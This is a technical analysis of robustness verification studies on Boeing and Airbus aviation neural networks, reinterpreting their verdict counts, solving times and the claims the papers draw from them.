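A vehicle's label is stable if the lowest value of d in the ball is at least a, and a person's label is stable if the highest value is at most −b. For an airplane that the network correctly reports as novel, d has to stay between −b and a, so the verifier must check both the lowest and highest values.

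The usual test, as in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), only checks that the margin stays above zero. That is too weak for Boeing's rule, because a vehicle image can keep a higher score for "vehicle" than for "person" and still fall into the middle range. The paper on Boeing's classifier defines robustness as an unchanged label, which implies that the thresholds apply, but it does not show how the integer program encoded them. If the program compared only the two scores, a "robust" verdict would not guarantee an unchanged label.

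The order of the ranges also determines which error comes first. As an image changes gradually, d changes gradually too. If the ball around a vehicle image contains an image that the network labels a person, it must also contain one labeled novel, on the straight line between those two images. Suppose both thresholds were 0.9, so that a and b are about 2.20, and the network gave a vehicle a confidence of 0.95, for which d is about 2.94. The network would label the vehicle novel if d fell by 0.75, but would label it a person only if d fell by 5.14, almost seven times as much.

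### The verdicts

Venus had two hours for each query on the 20 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images.

| ε | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values, which is usually 0 to 1.

Venus proved that all 20 labels were stable at ε = 0.0001, but only 6 at ε = 0.001. Of the other 14, it showed that 2 were unstable and ran out of time on 12, so anywhere from 6 to 18 of the labels may be stable at 0.001. At 0.01, the number is between 0 and 10.

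The two images that failed at 0.001 must also be non-robust at 0.01, but they aren't necessarily among the ten for which Venus found counterexamples at 0.01. If Venus left both undecided, at least twelve images would be non-robust at 0.01. The paper doesn't list verdicts for each image, so readers can't tell whether the two are among the ten.

The paper claims more about the undecided images than its method supports. It argues that Venus is complete, so a longer time limit would certify the network as robust on them. But completeness guarantees only an eventual verdict, which could also be a counterexample. At 0.01, every query that Venus settled ended in a counterexample, so it would be odd to expect all ten remaining queries to end in proofs of robustness.

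### A vehicle reported as a novel object

The paper describes only one of the counterexamples. In it, the network correctly labels a picture of a vehicle, but after changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, it labels the picture a novel object. The order of the ranges makes this error the expected one, since a vehicle's score difference has to pass through the middle range, which means "novel object", before it can reach "person".

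By the paper's definition, this is a false alarm. Its harm depends on how the aircraft responds to novel objects, which the paper doesn't describe. A cautious system would treat any unknown object in its path as an obstacle and stop or break off the approach, as it might have done for a vehicle anyway. The error would matter more in a system that uses the label to predict how the object will move, because the system would lose that prediction. It would also matter if the system passed novel objects to a human operator, who may learn to ignore the alarms because the network already raises a false one for one known object in five.

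Errors in the other direction are probably worse. If a small change made the network label a correctly rejected airplane a "vehicle", the aircraft would lose its only warning that the network had no training on such objects. Kouvaros and colleagues do not say whether any of their counterexamples did this or changed a person's label to "vehicle". They suggest adding counterexamples to the training set to make the network more robust, but report no retraining.

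### How much 20 images can show

The 20 proofs at ε = 0.0001 establish that those 20 images are robust, but the images are only a sample of the data set. If fewer than about 86% of the correctly labelled images were robust at that ε, a random draw of 20 would contain only robust ones less than 5% of the time. It is reasonable to conclude that at least 86% are robust, though a failure rate of 10% would still be compatible with the result. The paper's claim that the network "is robust" to the smallest perturbation is stronger than that conclusion.

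The same reasoning gives firmer evidence that instability is common at ε = 0.01. At least ten of the 20 images were non-robust, so the non-robust share of all correctly labelled images is very probably above 30%. Twenty images are too few to show whether that share is about a third or nearly all.

Both estimates apply to Boeing's data set, not to future flights. The images come from continuous sequences in which neighboring frames look much alike, so the data set covers fewer distinct situations than its number of images suggests. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats the dependence on a finite set of images as a weakness of local robustness itself. It proposes evaluating robustness over a much larger set with a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling the data. The result applies only to images the model can generate, so its relevance to real images depends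 on how well the generated ones represent them.

The paper also does not break its verdicts down by class. The 20 images could include no airplanes, in which case the study would contain no evidence on whether a correct report of a novel object is stable. Stability could well differ between classes, because an airplane's score difference can leave its range at either end. It also depends on the thresholds, since raising them widens the middle range, which makes reports of novel objects more stable and the labels "vehicle" and "person" less stable.

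The sample also excludes images that the network misclassifies. If the 30% error rate applies to the same data, the network labels about 70% of the images correctly. At ε = 0.01, at most half of the sampled labels were stable, so a rough upper estimate is that 35% of all images have a label that is both correct and stable.

### The landing assistant

The paper's other Boeing network, a landing assistant, is meant for airports without a control tower, where no controller keeps private aircraft apart from other traffic. It estimates the probability that the landing airplane will collide with a vehicle on the ground. If the estimate exceeds 0.75 for any vehicle, the system rejects the landing and the airplane goes around for another approach.

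The network's eight inputs are two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for the airplane and the same four values for the vehicle (the "Intruder" in the paper). It has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs each and one output, the collision probability. Boeing trained it on data from a simulator that moves vehicles around a flat 10 km by 10 km square. The airplane has the dynamics of a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop, and the vehicles sometimes break the traffic rules. Each training sample is labelled 1 if its simulation run ended in a collision and 0 otherwise.

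Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 samples from safe runs and 50 from runs in which the network had correctly predicted a collision. They checked whether the probability stays at or below 0.75 throughout the ball for the safe samples, and at or above 0.75 for the collision samples. Venus settled every query in less than a second. All 50 safe cases were robust at all six values of ε, from 0.05 to 1.5. Of the collision cases, 48 were robust up to ε = 0.5, 47 at ε = 1 and 45 at ε = 1.5.

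All the failures are therefore dangerous, because a small input error lets a landing continue that the system should have rejected. The threshold makes such failures more likely. In the sum that goes into the final sigmoid, a collision case with a probability of 0.8 is only 0.29 above the threshold, while a safe case with a probability of 0.2 is 2.48 below it.

The paper suggests that collision cases fail because a larger ε admits situations in which the system shouldn't reject the landing. Whether this is plausible depends on the units of ε, which the paper doesn't give. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a related Boeing simulator for avoiding other aircraft in flight. It uses metres, degrees and metres per second, and rescales all values to between −1 and 1 before the network receives them.

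The landing assistant's ε can't be measured on that rescaled range. Venus proved both a safe case and a collision case robust at ε = 1.5. If all inputs lay between −1 and 1, each input could differ by at most 2 between the two cases, so the point halfway between them would be within 1 of both. The probability at that point would then have to be at most 0.75 by the safe case's proof and at least 0.75 by the collision case's proof. The same would hold for every nearby point, so the network would have to output exactly 0.75 throughout a region, which is hardly credible.

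ε seems more likely to be in physical units. If these are metres, degrees and metres per second, then ε = 1.5 allows a position error of only 1.5 metres on a square 10 kilometres wide, and robustness up to that level is a modest achievement. Errors that small could turn a collision into a miss only if it was already close to being one. The two collision cases that fail at ε = 0.05 would have to lie almost exactly on the threshold between collision and miss.

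Changing all eight inputs at once corresponds to a fault in every sensor. To model a more realistic failure, Kouvaros and colleagues varied one input at a time on 50 collision cases. At ε = 1, varying the Intruder's speed made three cases fail, and varying any one of the other seven inputs made one case fail. They explain that a slower vehicle may not reach the airplane's path in time to collide. This is reasonable, but only two extra cases support it. The single failures may all be the same case, one close to the threshold, but the paper doesn't identify them.

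### Why the fast proofs don't carry over to images

Venus needed roughly a tenth of a second for a typical landing query and about 40 minutes for the average image query at the smallest ε. The landing assistant is easier to verify because it has only 256 ReLUs, compared with about 100,000 neurons in the image classifier, and few enough inputs for input splitting to be practical. Going by the layer sizes, the classifier has fewer weights and biases than the landing assistant, about 10,300 compared with 17,800, but its convolutional layers reuse them at thousands of positions. Each position adds a ReLU that the verifier may have to split.

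The two sets of proofs also concern different kinds of error. A proof for the landing assistant covers errors of up to ε in the positions, headings and speeds it receives. If a camera system supplied those numbers and placed a vehicle 300 metres from its true position, the proof would not apply.

Darren Cofer of the aerospace company Collins makes the same distinction in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), when he considers which networks could be approved for aircraft first. He would start safety-critical uses with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, "not images", and calls perception networks the hardest to verify because of their size and requirements. With numerical inputs, engineers can write down what the aircraft should do in a given situation and check whether the network does it. His example is another small Boeing network, which plans turns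 to avoid other aircraft. Using Marabou, he and his colleagues found that it does not plan a turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Nobody has a comparable formula for which arrangements of pixels show a vehicle, so the image study could only test whether the label stays the same.

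## What did the tests on Airbus's runway object classifier find?

Elboher and colleagues ran Marabou on an Airbus network that classifies nearly the same objects as Boeing's, but in pictures taken while taxiing instead of landing. When each pixel could change independently by up to 0.05, Marabou proved 235 of 1,097 labels stable, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. When all pixels brightened or darkened by the same amount, 958 labels were stable for shifts of up to 0.5. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. The counts are consistent with this, but no network could be more vulnerable to brightness changes than to noise at equal limits, because the permitted noise includes those brightness changes.

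### Small grey pictures from the taxiway

The pictures come from ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), a project that Airbus concluded in 2020. Elboher and colleagues report that Airbus collected video on 400 flights over two years, while Airbus (2020) reports collecting it on about 450 of more than 500 test flights. The study uses only video from taxiing, when pilots have to watch for anything on the tarmac while handling the aircraft and the flight plan.

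The researchers cut a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels from each frame, centred on one object or, for the label "negative", on a place without an object. They then shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels, so each remaining pixel represents a block of 7 by 7. The paper doesn't say how they shrank the images. If each new pixel is the average of its block, a proof for the small image also holds for the large one, because changing every original pixel by at most ε changes every average by at most ε. Some other methods give a few pixels negative weights, which can amplify a change, so the proof would hold only for a smaller ε in the large image.

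The network has roughly 8,000 ReLUs and labels 85.3% of the test images correctly. Elboher and colleagues say in a footnote that Airbus will not use it in its current form in its products and is developing more robust models, partly using analyses like theirs. A working system would also need another component to find the object and centre the picture on it. Unlike Boeing's classifier, the network cannot label an object as novel, so it would have to label an animal on the taxiway as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing.

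### Brightness and contrast as a single number

A verifier built for pixel noise expects a separate range for each input. Brightness doesn't fit this format directly, because all the pixels have to move together. Elboher and colleagues solved the problem by adding a layer in front of the network. The new layer takes the original pixel values x′ᵢ and one extra input b, and computes

xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b.

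A pure brightness query fixes every x′ᵢ at its original value and lets b vary between −β and β. The set of allowed images is then a line segment instead of a 1,024-dimensional box. To add noise, the query also lets each x′ᵢ vary by up to ε. The sum is still linear, so the verifier can handle both changes in one query.

A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a mean value µ by a factor c:

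xᵢ = µ + c(x′ᵢ − µ).

The factor c varies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and the mean µ is 0.2585 for every image. A pixel with the value 0.4585, 0.2 above µ, rises to 0.5585 at c = 1.5 and falls to 0.3585 at c = 0.5. Because µ is fixed, raising the contrast of an image whose average pixel value is above µ also makes it brighter.

Here c is the only input, and the distances x′ᵢ − µ are the weights of the new layer, so the researchers had to build a separate network for each image. If the pixels could vary too, the layer would have to multiply two unknowns, c and x′ᵢ, but verifiers such as Marabou need linear layers. The paper concludes that there is "no immediate way" to include noise, which is true of noise added before the scaling. Noise added afterwards, as nᵢ in µ + c(x′ᵢ − µ) + nᵢ, would keep the formula linear because x′ᵢ would still be a constant. Adding a brightness shift b after the scaling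 would also keep it linear, and Elboher and colleagues list that combination as future work.

Neither formula limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel value of 0.8 shifted by 0.5 becomes 1.3, but a camera would record it as 1, which is white. At large shifts, the proofs therefore cover some pictures that no camera can produce and miss the overexposed pictures that a camera would produce.

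### The verdicts for noise

Elboher and colleagues started with the 1,145 correctly labelled test images. They allowed Marabou 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours for all the noise and brightness queries on one image. They excluded 48 images whose analysis ran out of time, leaving 1,097. They report how many images were robust and how many were non-robust at each setting. At settings that include noise, these counts don't add up to 1,097, so the remaining images must be undecided.

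| Noise ε | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided | Share that may be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 21.4% to 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1.3% to 24.4% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 | 0.4% to 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 | 0.2% to 0.9% |

The paper's chart shows only the proved share, which is the lower end of each range. (For ε = 0.05 it gives 22.2%, although 235 out of 1,097 is 21.4%.) The counterexamples at 0.05 show that three labels in ten can change, but a reader who took the chart as a measure of robustness would conclude that nearly four in five can. The results are much less uncertain at 0.1 and above. At least three quarters of the labels can change at 0.1, and almost all can at 0.2.

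The 48 omitted images are also undecided and were probably harder than average, so including them would widen these ranges. The effect is small at 0.05, where the robust share would lie between 20.5% and 71.6%, but at 0.2 the upper limit would rise from 0.9% to about 5%.

Even the smallest noise setting, 0.05, is fairly large. Pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, since the definition of contrast puts their mean in that range, so 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. The study has no results for noise of one or two steps, where the network may well do much better.

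### The verdicts for brightness and contrast

Marabou settled every pure brightness query on the 1,097 images. When only b varies, the scores change linearly between the points where some ReLU switches on or off, so the search is much simpler than one over 1,024 independent pixels.

| Brightness β | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1,044 | 53 | 0 |
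| 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 988 | 109 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |

The contrast results cover all 1,145 correctly labelled images, so their percentages refer to a slightly different set.

| Contrast γ | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1,065 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1,009 | 136 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 942 | 203 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 680 | 465 | 0 |
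| 0.7 | 490 | 654 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 308 | 836 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

According to the paper's text, no contrast query timed out, but the table has five undecided entries. Both can be true if Marabou stopped with an error. The undecided queries ended after about a minute on average, far short of the time limit.

The steep fall at large γ is expected. At γ = 0.9 the factor c can be as low as 0.1, which leaves a nearly uniform grey picture. At c = 0 all pictures would be identical, so the network would give them all the same label. The 241 images that are still robust at γ = 0.9 may be the ones that the network gives the same label as an almost blank picture, but the paper doesn't break the results down by class.

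At a setting of 0.1, the network is similarly robust to brightness and contrast changes, with failures of 2.2% and 3.7%. At 0.5, the contrast change alters 26.7% of the labels and the brightness change 12.7%, although Elboher and colleagues describe the network's robustness to the two as similar. The contrast change causes more failures even though it changes the pixels less. No pixel is more than about 0.74 from the mean of 0.2585, so a contrast change of 0.5 moves a pixel by 0.37 at most, while a brightness change can move all of them by 0.5.

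### Is the network really more vulnerable to noise?

With a limit of 0.1, brightness changes can alter 24 labels and noise can alter at least 829. The same limit makes noise a harder test, because a brightness change is set by one number, while noise can change each of the 1,024 pixels independently and the verifier considers the worst combination.

The noise ball also includes shifting every pixel by the same 0.1. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sketch that places brightness changes inside the ball. For any network, a label that withstands all noise of up to 0.1 therefore withstands all brightness shifts of up to 0.1. Nearly the same is true of contrast, because a contrast change of γ moves every pixel by less than γ. The comparison could have ended in a tie, but it could not have shown that the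 network was more vulnerable to brightness shifts than to noise.

We can learn something about the network from the size of the gap, though a gap this wide needs no special explanation. If the invented one-layer classifier had as many weights of +0.001 as of −0.001, the effects of a brightness shift of any size would cancel out, leaving the lead of "vehicle" over "person" unchanged. Worst-case noise would still change every pixel in the direction that lowers the lead. A network that recognises shapes by comparing light and dark areas probably has many weights that cancel in this way.

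The difference also matters because engineers can reduce a camera's noise and monitor its quality, but they can't control the weather or the time of day. Elboher and colleagues therefore find it reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise. The noise sources they list include heat in the sensor and poor light, which produce mostly random noise. The 325 counterexamples at 0.05 are worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary sensor noise of that size would change the label. The brightness result would be just as reassuring if the network also resisted noise.

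### Noise and brightness together

The reassurance weakens when both changes occur at once. The next table keeps the noise at 0.05 and adds brightness.

| Brightness β, with noise of 0.05 | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
| 0.2 | 146 | 424 | 527 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 484 | 513 |
| 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 1,093 (as printed) | unclear |

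The last row contains an error, because 52 and 1,093 add up to 1,145, more than the 1,097 images analysed. Someone may have subtracted the 52 proofs from the full set of correctly labelled images, which would count all undecided images as non-robust. The true number of non-robust images is at least 533, because every counterexample at 0.4 is still one at 0.5, and at most 1,045, because 52 of the 1,097 images were proved robust.

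Without noise, a brightness change of 0.4 changes 109 of 1,097 labels, or about one in ten. With noise of 0.05, adding the same brightness change raises known failures by 208 and reduces proofs from 235 to 69, probably because a brightness change often lowers the margin without changing the label, so less noise is then enough to change it. Images taken at dusk are darker and noisier than those taken at noon, so the combined results are more relevant to them than either test alone.

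At higher noise, few labels are stable even without brightness changes, so brightness changes can make few more unstable. With β = 0.5 and noise of 0.1, 6 images are robust, 936 are non-robust and 155 are undecided. The corresponding counts are 3, 1,075 and 19 at noise of 0.15, and 0, 1,091 and 6 at 0.2. Oddly, at noise of 0.2, Marabou proved one label stable for brightness changes of up to 0.1, but two for changes of up to 0.2. A label that is stable over the larger range is also stable over the smaller one, so at least one of the five images left undecided at 0.1 must be robust.

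### Comparison with Boeing's network

These results don't show whether Airbus's network is more stable than Boeing's. Marabou proved 21% of the Airbus labels stable at ε = 0.05, and up to 70% could be. Nobody tested Boeing's network at 0.05, but at 0.01 Venus proved none of its 20 labels stable and left ten undecided. Even if both studies use the same pixel scale, which the Boeing paper doesn't state, anywhere from none to half of the Boeing labels could be stable at 0.05. That range overlaps with the Airbus range.

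Boeing's images have about 190 times as many values as Airbus's, so noise can affect the output more if the network responds to fine detail. A network that first averaged blocks of pixels wouldn't have this disadvantage, because averaging doesn't increase the largest change. Boeing's confidence threshold also makes a label easier to lose than in the Airbus network, which just picks the highest score. So we can't tell from these studies which manufacturer trained the more robust network.

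The Airbus study used 1,097 test images instead of 20, so its results depend much less on which images were chosen. Most of the remaining uncertainty at 0.05 comes from the undecided queries. However, the study gives no details of its counterexamples. The system would miss a person on the taxiway who was relabelled as "negative", but it would still see a vehicle relabelled as an aircraft as an obstacle. The published counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

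Elboher and colleagues say that verification's limited scalability is a significant challenge. They plan to test larger Airbus networks with higher-resolution images, which they hope to make possible by first replacing a network with a smaller, simplified one. They also want to use the version of Marabou that produces proofs. More recent work on a runway classifier, by Durand and colleagues, comes from the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence rather than Airbus. It examines camera movements instead of independent pixel noise.

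## Why does verification take longer as epsilon grows?

A larger ε widens the range of values each neuron's sum can take, so more ReLUs become unstable and the verifier has more cases to search. The search is usually longest when ε is close to the point at which the label can first change. At much larger ε, so many images within ε of the original have a different label that the verifier soon finds one. The times measured on Boeing's network are mostly from the range of ε where verification time rises, and those on Airbus's network are mostly from the range where it falls, though unfinished queries make both sets of times hard to interpret.

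### Wider ranges and more cases

Increasing ε can make more ReLUs in the first layer unstable. Let z₀ be a neuron's sum for the original image, and let W be the total of its weights' absolute values. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, the sum can lie anywhere from z₀ − εW to z₀ + εW. The neuron's ReLU is unstable if εW > |z₀|. In the two-pixel network used earlier, both ReLUs have z₀ = −0.05 and W = 2, so both become unstable once ε exceeds 0.025.

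Each first-layer neuron in Boeing's network has 75 weights. If their average size were 0.05, W would be 3.75, and the neuron's sum could move by 0.000375 at ε = 0.0001 and by 0.00375 at ε = 0.001. If the sums are spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero, about ten times as many ReLUs are unstable at the larger ε. An increase from 20 unstable ReLUs to 200 would raise the number of on/off combinations from about a million to a 61-digit number. The ranges of possible sums widen further in later layers.

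Verifiers use bounds to discard most of these combinations in groups, but the bounds loosen as ε grows. The upper line that encloses an unstable ReLU is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). In the two-pixel network, this gap is 0.024 at ε = 0.04 and 0.072 at ε = 0.08, so doubling ε triples the error that each ReLU can contribute. The true margin also shrinks, which leaves less room for error, so the verifier has to split more ReLUs before its bounds are tight enough to settle a case.

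The ReluSplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition makes queries harder by adding unstable ReLUs without changing what the network computes. For example, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same output but contains two unstable ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools each found all 24 known counterexamples but proved between 9 and 96 labels stable. The benchmark mixes original and altered networks, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the added ReLUs. They do fit the explanation that unstable ReLUs make verification harder, because a proof has to deal with every one of them, while an attack only needs to run the network and follow its gradients.

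### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Kouvaros and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because every other NP problem can be translated into them. A verifier that was fast on every query could therefore also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for these problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

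A logic puzzle is a simple example of the translation. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true, so summing one such ReLU per clause counts the false clauses. To rule out fractional inputs, the network also sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x, since this term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Any input that makes both sums zero solves the puzzle.

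NP-completeness describes the hardest queries over all networks, so a given image may still be easy to verify. If every ReLU is stable throughout the ball, the network is linear there, and one pass of linear bounds gives the exact minimum of the margin, however many neurons the network has. Even translated puzzles can be manageable. The 2026 competition included 100 of them with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all with a limit of about 100 seconds per query.

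The result also doesn't show how ε affects verification time. A query with a large ε may be very easy, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample.

### The hardest queries are near the robustness limit

An image's robustness limit is the smallest ε at which some image in the ball has a different label. For the two-pixel network, the lowest margin in the ball is 0.15 − 2ε once the ReLUs are unstable, so the limit is 0.075. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 4ε on the margin, which proves the label is stable when ε is below 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.075, the label is still stable, but the verifier needs linear bounds or splits to prove it.

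The same happens on a larger scale in a deep network. When epsilon is well below the limit, the lowest margin is large and rough bounds are enough to prove that the label holds. As epsilon approaches the limit, that margin shrinks almost to zero, so the verifier must keep splitting until its bounds are almost exact in every case.

Just above the limit, a counterexample exists but is hard to find. At ε = 0.08, only about 0.4% of the images in the two-pixel ball change the label, and they all lie in two corners of the square. At ε = 0.2, the share is 39%, so a few random guesses would probably find a counterexample. With thousands of pixels, the share just above the limit can be far smaller than 0.4%, because many pixels may have to change in particular directions at once. A gradient-based attack does much better than guessing, but if it fails, the verifier has to search as it would to prove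 the label stable.

Each image has its own limit, so the average verification time over many images at one ε depends on the proportions of easy proofs, easy counterexamples and hard queries near their images' limits.

### Boeing's solving times

Kouvaros and colleagues ran Venus on a computer with a ten-core processor and 128 GB of memory, and stopped any query still running after 7,200 seconds. The last column below shows mean times calculated from their figures, counting every unfinished query as 7,200 seconds, so the true means must be at least this high.

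| ε | Average time for a proof | Average time for a counterexample | Unfinished queries (of 20) | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,500 s | none found | 0 | 2,500 s |
| 0.001 | 2,720 s | 4,850 s | 12 | 5,621 s |
| 0.01 | none found | 4,200 s | 10 | 5,700 s |

Average proof time rose only 9% when ε increased from 0.0001 to 0.001, but the first average covers all 20 images, while the second covers only the six that Venus could prove within two hours. Those six were probably easier than the rest. The paper doesn't give their individual times at 0.0001, so readers can't tell how much longer the same images took at 0.001.

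The median is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how long the unfinished queries would have run. Venus returned its proofs within an hour at an epsilon of 0.0001, but more than half of the queries ran for over two hours at 0.001, so the median at least doubled. This is consistent with the mechanism described above.

Setup time may also hide part of the growth. Before it starts searching, Venus has to calculate ranges for about 100,000 neurons and build the integer program, which takes time even at the smallest ε. If setup took most of the 2,500 seconds, the search could have become several times longer without changing the average much. The paper doesn't report the two times separately.

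The figures tell us less about how verification time changes between 0.001 and 0.01. The lowest possible means are almost equal, and at least half of the queries were unfinished at each setting, so either could have the higher true mean. Counterexamples took less time on average at 0.01, as expected further above the limit, but the 4,850-second average comes from only two images.

An attack before the search might have saved much of the seventy minutes it took to find a counterexample, but the paper describes no such attack. In the 2026 competition, the simple baseline tool SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on two networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes. The winning tool found the same number, but it also proved 127 labels stable, while SuperSimple proved none. That difference is partly by design, since the proposers had removed images whose labels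 ordinary linear bounds could prove stable.

### Airbus's solving times

Marabou's times on the Airbus network look very different. The next table shows Elboher and colleagues' results for noise without brightness changes. The last column is again calculated from their figures and assumes that every undecided query used its full limit of 22,500 seconds. This estimate is only a rough guide, because some queries may have stopped earlier with an error.

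| Noise ε | Average time for a proof | Proofs behind the average | Average time for a counterexample | Rough mean with undecided queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 315 s | 221 | 51 s | 11,200 s |
| 0.1 | 1,887 s | 10 | 51 s | 5,300 s |
| 0.15 | 2,359 s | 2 | 39 s | 1,200 s |
| 0.2 | 77 s | 2 | 36 s | 200 s |

Proofs seem to get slower as epsilon grows to 0.15, then suddenly become 30 times faster. The last two averages come from two images each, so other images could have changed either average a lot.

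The four average proof times also have no images in common. Elboher and colleagues did not run a query if its answer followed from another query's result, so each robust image counts only at the largest ε for which Marabou proved it stable. The two images behind the 77-second average are the most robust. They may have been easy to verify because their margins were large, and their times at smaller ε are unknown. The increase from 315 to 2,359 seconds is also between different images, so it doesn't measure how much longer a single image takes as ε grows.

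Marabou found counterexamples in under a minute on average at all four settings. This fits with the values of ε being well above most images' limits. At ε = 0.05, however, Marabou left 537 queries undecided. Some of these probably have counterexamples that are hard to find, which would have raised the average if Marabou had found them.

On the Airbus network, the rough mean verification time falls at every step as ε grows from 0.05 to 0.2, mainly because the number of undecided queries drops from 537 to 8. Together with Boeing's times, this suggests that verification time rises and then falls as ε grows. The evidence for a single curve is weak, though, because the two studies used different networks, verifiers and time limits. Verifying one network at values of ε both far below and far above its typical limit would test this properly.

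Brightness queries show that much of the verification time comes from letting pixels move independently. With no noise, Marabou's average proof time stayed between 70 and 84 seconds as the permitted brightness shift rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Proof times for contrast varied more, averaging 19 seconds at a limit of 0.1, 284 seconds at 0.6 and 64 seconds at 0.9.

With noise of 0.05, the average time to find a counterexample rose from 51 seconds without brightness changes to 1,458 seconds with shifts of up to 0.4. The second average covers only 50 queries, because another 483 counterexamples carried over from smaller changes and needed no new search. Those 50 were likely the harder ones, so the increase doesn't mean that counterexamples in general became harder to find.

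### Using one verdict to settle others

These deductions work because a proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε remains valid at every larger ε. This monotonicity means that as ε increases, the correct verdict for an image can change only once, from robust to non-robust.

If a label is stable at one perturbation limit, it is also stable at every smaller limit, so binary search can find where it stops being stable with few queries. Elboher and colleagues wanted verdicts at nine limits from 0.1 to 0.9. Their published counts imply that they tested every image at 0.5 first, then at 0.7 if the label was stable and at 0.2 if it wasn't. They needed 3,915 queries, about 3.4 per image instead of nine, and deduced the other 62% of the results.

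Noise and brightness together form a grid, with five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5. The Airbus algorithm starts at the highest noise and the lowest brightness and moves through the grid like this:

- If Marabou finds a counterexample, the image is also non-robust at that noise level with any larger brightness change. The algorithm fills in those results and moves to the next lower noise level.
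- If Marabou proves the label stable, the image is also robust at that brightness level with any smaller amount of noise. The algorithm fills in those results and moves to the next higher brightness level.

Each verdict settles the rest of a row or a column, so an image needs at most ten queries on this grid, compared with 30 for testing every combination. With m levels of each change, the number of queries grows in proportion to m instead of m². Queries at the starting point are also usually quick, since nearly all images are non-robust at noise of 0.2 and Marabou found those counterexamples in 36 seconds on average.

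An undecided query does not complete a row or a column. The algorithm then runs a binary search over the lower noise levels at the same brightness before moving on to the next brightness level, so the maximum of ten no longer applies. Elboher and colleagues ran 13,231 queries, about 12 per image, and deduced 59% of the results without running a query.

Avoiding 59% of the queries may save less than 59% of the time, because the queries that remain are often the slowest. Monotonicity can't settle an ε between the largest value proved robust and the smallest value with a known counterexample, and these values are closest to the limit, where queries take longest. Binary search for an image's exact limit has the same problem. Each step halves the remaining interval but also brings the next query closer to the limit, until a query times out.

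### What verifiers can do now

The yearly verification competition gives more recent information about computing requirements than the Boeing and Airbus studies. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. Four of the seven ranked tools ran on machines with GPUs that year, compared with ten of thirteen in 2026.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

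The overall share includes many small networks with only a few inputs. The table below covers four sets of image queries from the report by Ladner and colleagues. It shows the average where the limit differs between queries or the report gives only a total.

| Images and network | Numbers per image | Weights and biases | Time limit | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
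| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 158 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, "challenging certified training" | 3,072 or more | not listed | 360 s | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

The proposers of the first two sets removed images that ordinary linear bounds could verify, so the solved shares cover only the harder queries. The 100-second limit is also much shorter than the two hours Venus had.

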